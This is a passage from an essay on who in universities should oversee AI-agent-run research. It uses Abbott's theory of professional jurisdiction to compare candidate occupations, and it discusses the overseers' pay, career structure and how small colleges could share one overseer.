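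Each of the four would make an overseer's job smaller, but none would make the overseer unnecessary where agents do a great deal of work. A laboratory that runs two or three agent projects a year could reasonably manage with a trained PI, a registered plan and an occasional check by a colleague.

### Who would claim the work

If universities start paying for oversight, several groups of existing staff will think the work belongs to them. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that occupations compete for "jurisdiction", or control of tasks. New technology creates tasks that nobody controls yet, and neighbouring occupations try to claim them in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. They do better if they have abstract knowledge that lets them define the problem in their own terms. Psychiatrists, for instance, took over much of the work of treating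 people's everyday unhappiness from the clergy.

The table applies Abbott's theory to AI-run research. The last column matters most, because whichever group gets the oversight work will probably shape it to suit what that group already knows.

| Occupation | Basis for a claim | Main weakness | What oversight might become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compliance staff | They already apply funders' rules and have management's support | Few can judge a scientific result | Checking that the paperwork is complete |
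| Computing staff | They can read code and logs | They may have built the system, and may not know the field | Checking that the software ran correctly |
| Librarians | They know data management and literature searching | They have little authority in a laboratory | Checking records, citations and claims of novelty |
| Statisticians | They have a general theory of error and long experience of monitoring trials | Many won't know the instruments or the chemistry | Checking the design and the analysis |
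| Scientists in the field | They can tell whether a result makes sense | They may be friends or rivals of the PI, and want to do their own research | A more thorough kind of peer review |

Compliance offices have an early advantage in taking on oversight, because universities often respond to a scandal by writing a rule, and these offices administer the rules. Leaving oversight to them alone would be a poor outcome. An office that confirmed every project had a log, a plan and a signature could still have passed A-Lab's 41 compounds. Statisticians have the best claim in Abbott's terms, because their knowledge applies to every field, but that knowledge would not have enabled them to recognize that the supposed new materials were ordinary mixed oxides.

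Abbott also writes that these contests can end with one group winning full control, two groups dividing the work, or one group becoming subordinate or merely advising. Scientists have the most influence over how universities judge research, and they would probably accept an adviser more readily than an inspector. An adviser who can't pause a run is much less useful, so an institution that wants the overseer to have that power should write it into the job description before the bargaining begins.

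Dividing oversight among several occupations seems better than giving it all to one, as long as one person is still responsible for the whole. Restricting the work to members of a closed profession seems premature. The knowledge required would change with every new model, there is no proven examination, and the restriction might shut out people such as the chemists who corrected A-Lab.

### Pay, careers and small institutions

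A full-time overseer might cost $150,000 a year with benefits and have 1,500 hours for checking, enough for 500 three-hour checks at $300 each. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that checking is affordable where there is enough work to fill those hours. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each research question had a $3,000 budget for model use, so one check would add about 10%.

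Funding an overseer is harder than the total cost suggests. US federal grants reimburse part of a university's overheads, but the government caps the administrative part, as Masucci notes. A university that has already reached the cap would have to pay for an overseer itself or charge each project directly, and charging projects would make the overseer less independent.

An overseer paid several grades below the PI will find it hard to pause the PI's project, even if their contract allows it. Pay also affects recruitment, because the people who understand agents best can probably earn more at an AI company. Promoting overseers for the number of papers they approve would encourage leniency, while promoting them for the number of projects they pause would encourage needless pauses. The share of planted errors they find would be a fairer measure.

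A permanent job would give an overseer time to build skill, but after ten years away from the bench a chemist may no longer notice that a pump sounds wrong. Institutions could instead let scientists do the job for two or three years, or for two days a week. They would stay in practice, but might hesitate to stop a colleague who will later vote on their promotion. Overseeing a different department, or the same field at another university, would reduce that pressure.

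A small college with 20 AI-run projects a year would pay $7,500 per check for the same full-time overseer. It would do better to share one with other colleges. A body such as the Federal Demonstration Partnership, which has 217 institutional members, could organise a trial.

Ethics review shows that buying oversight from outside has both promise and danger. Many American institutions pay independent boards to review their studies. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its undercover investigators had sent a fictitious trial of a surgical gel to three of these boards. Two rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. Colleges that share an overseer should therefore pay for the service jointly, so that no single principal investigator is the customer, and occasionally plant errors to test the overseer. A college with a robotic laboratory would still need someone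 on site who can switch it off.
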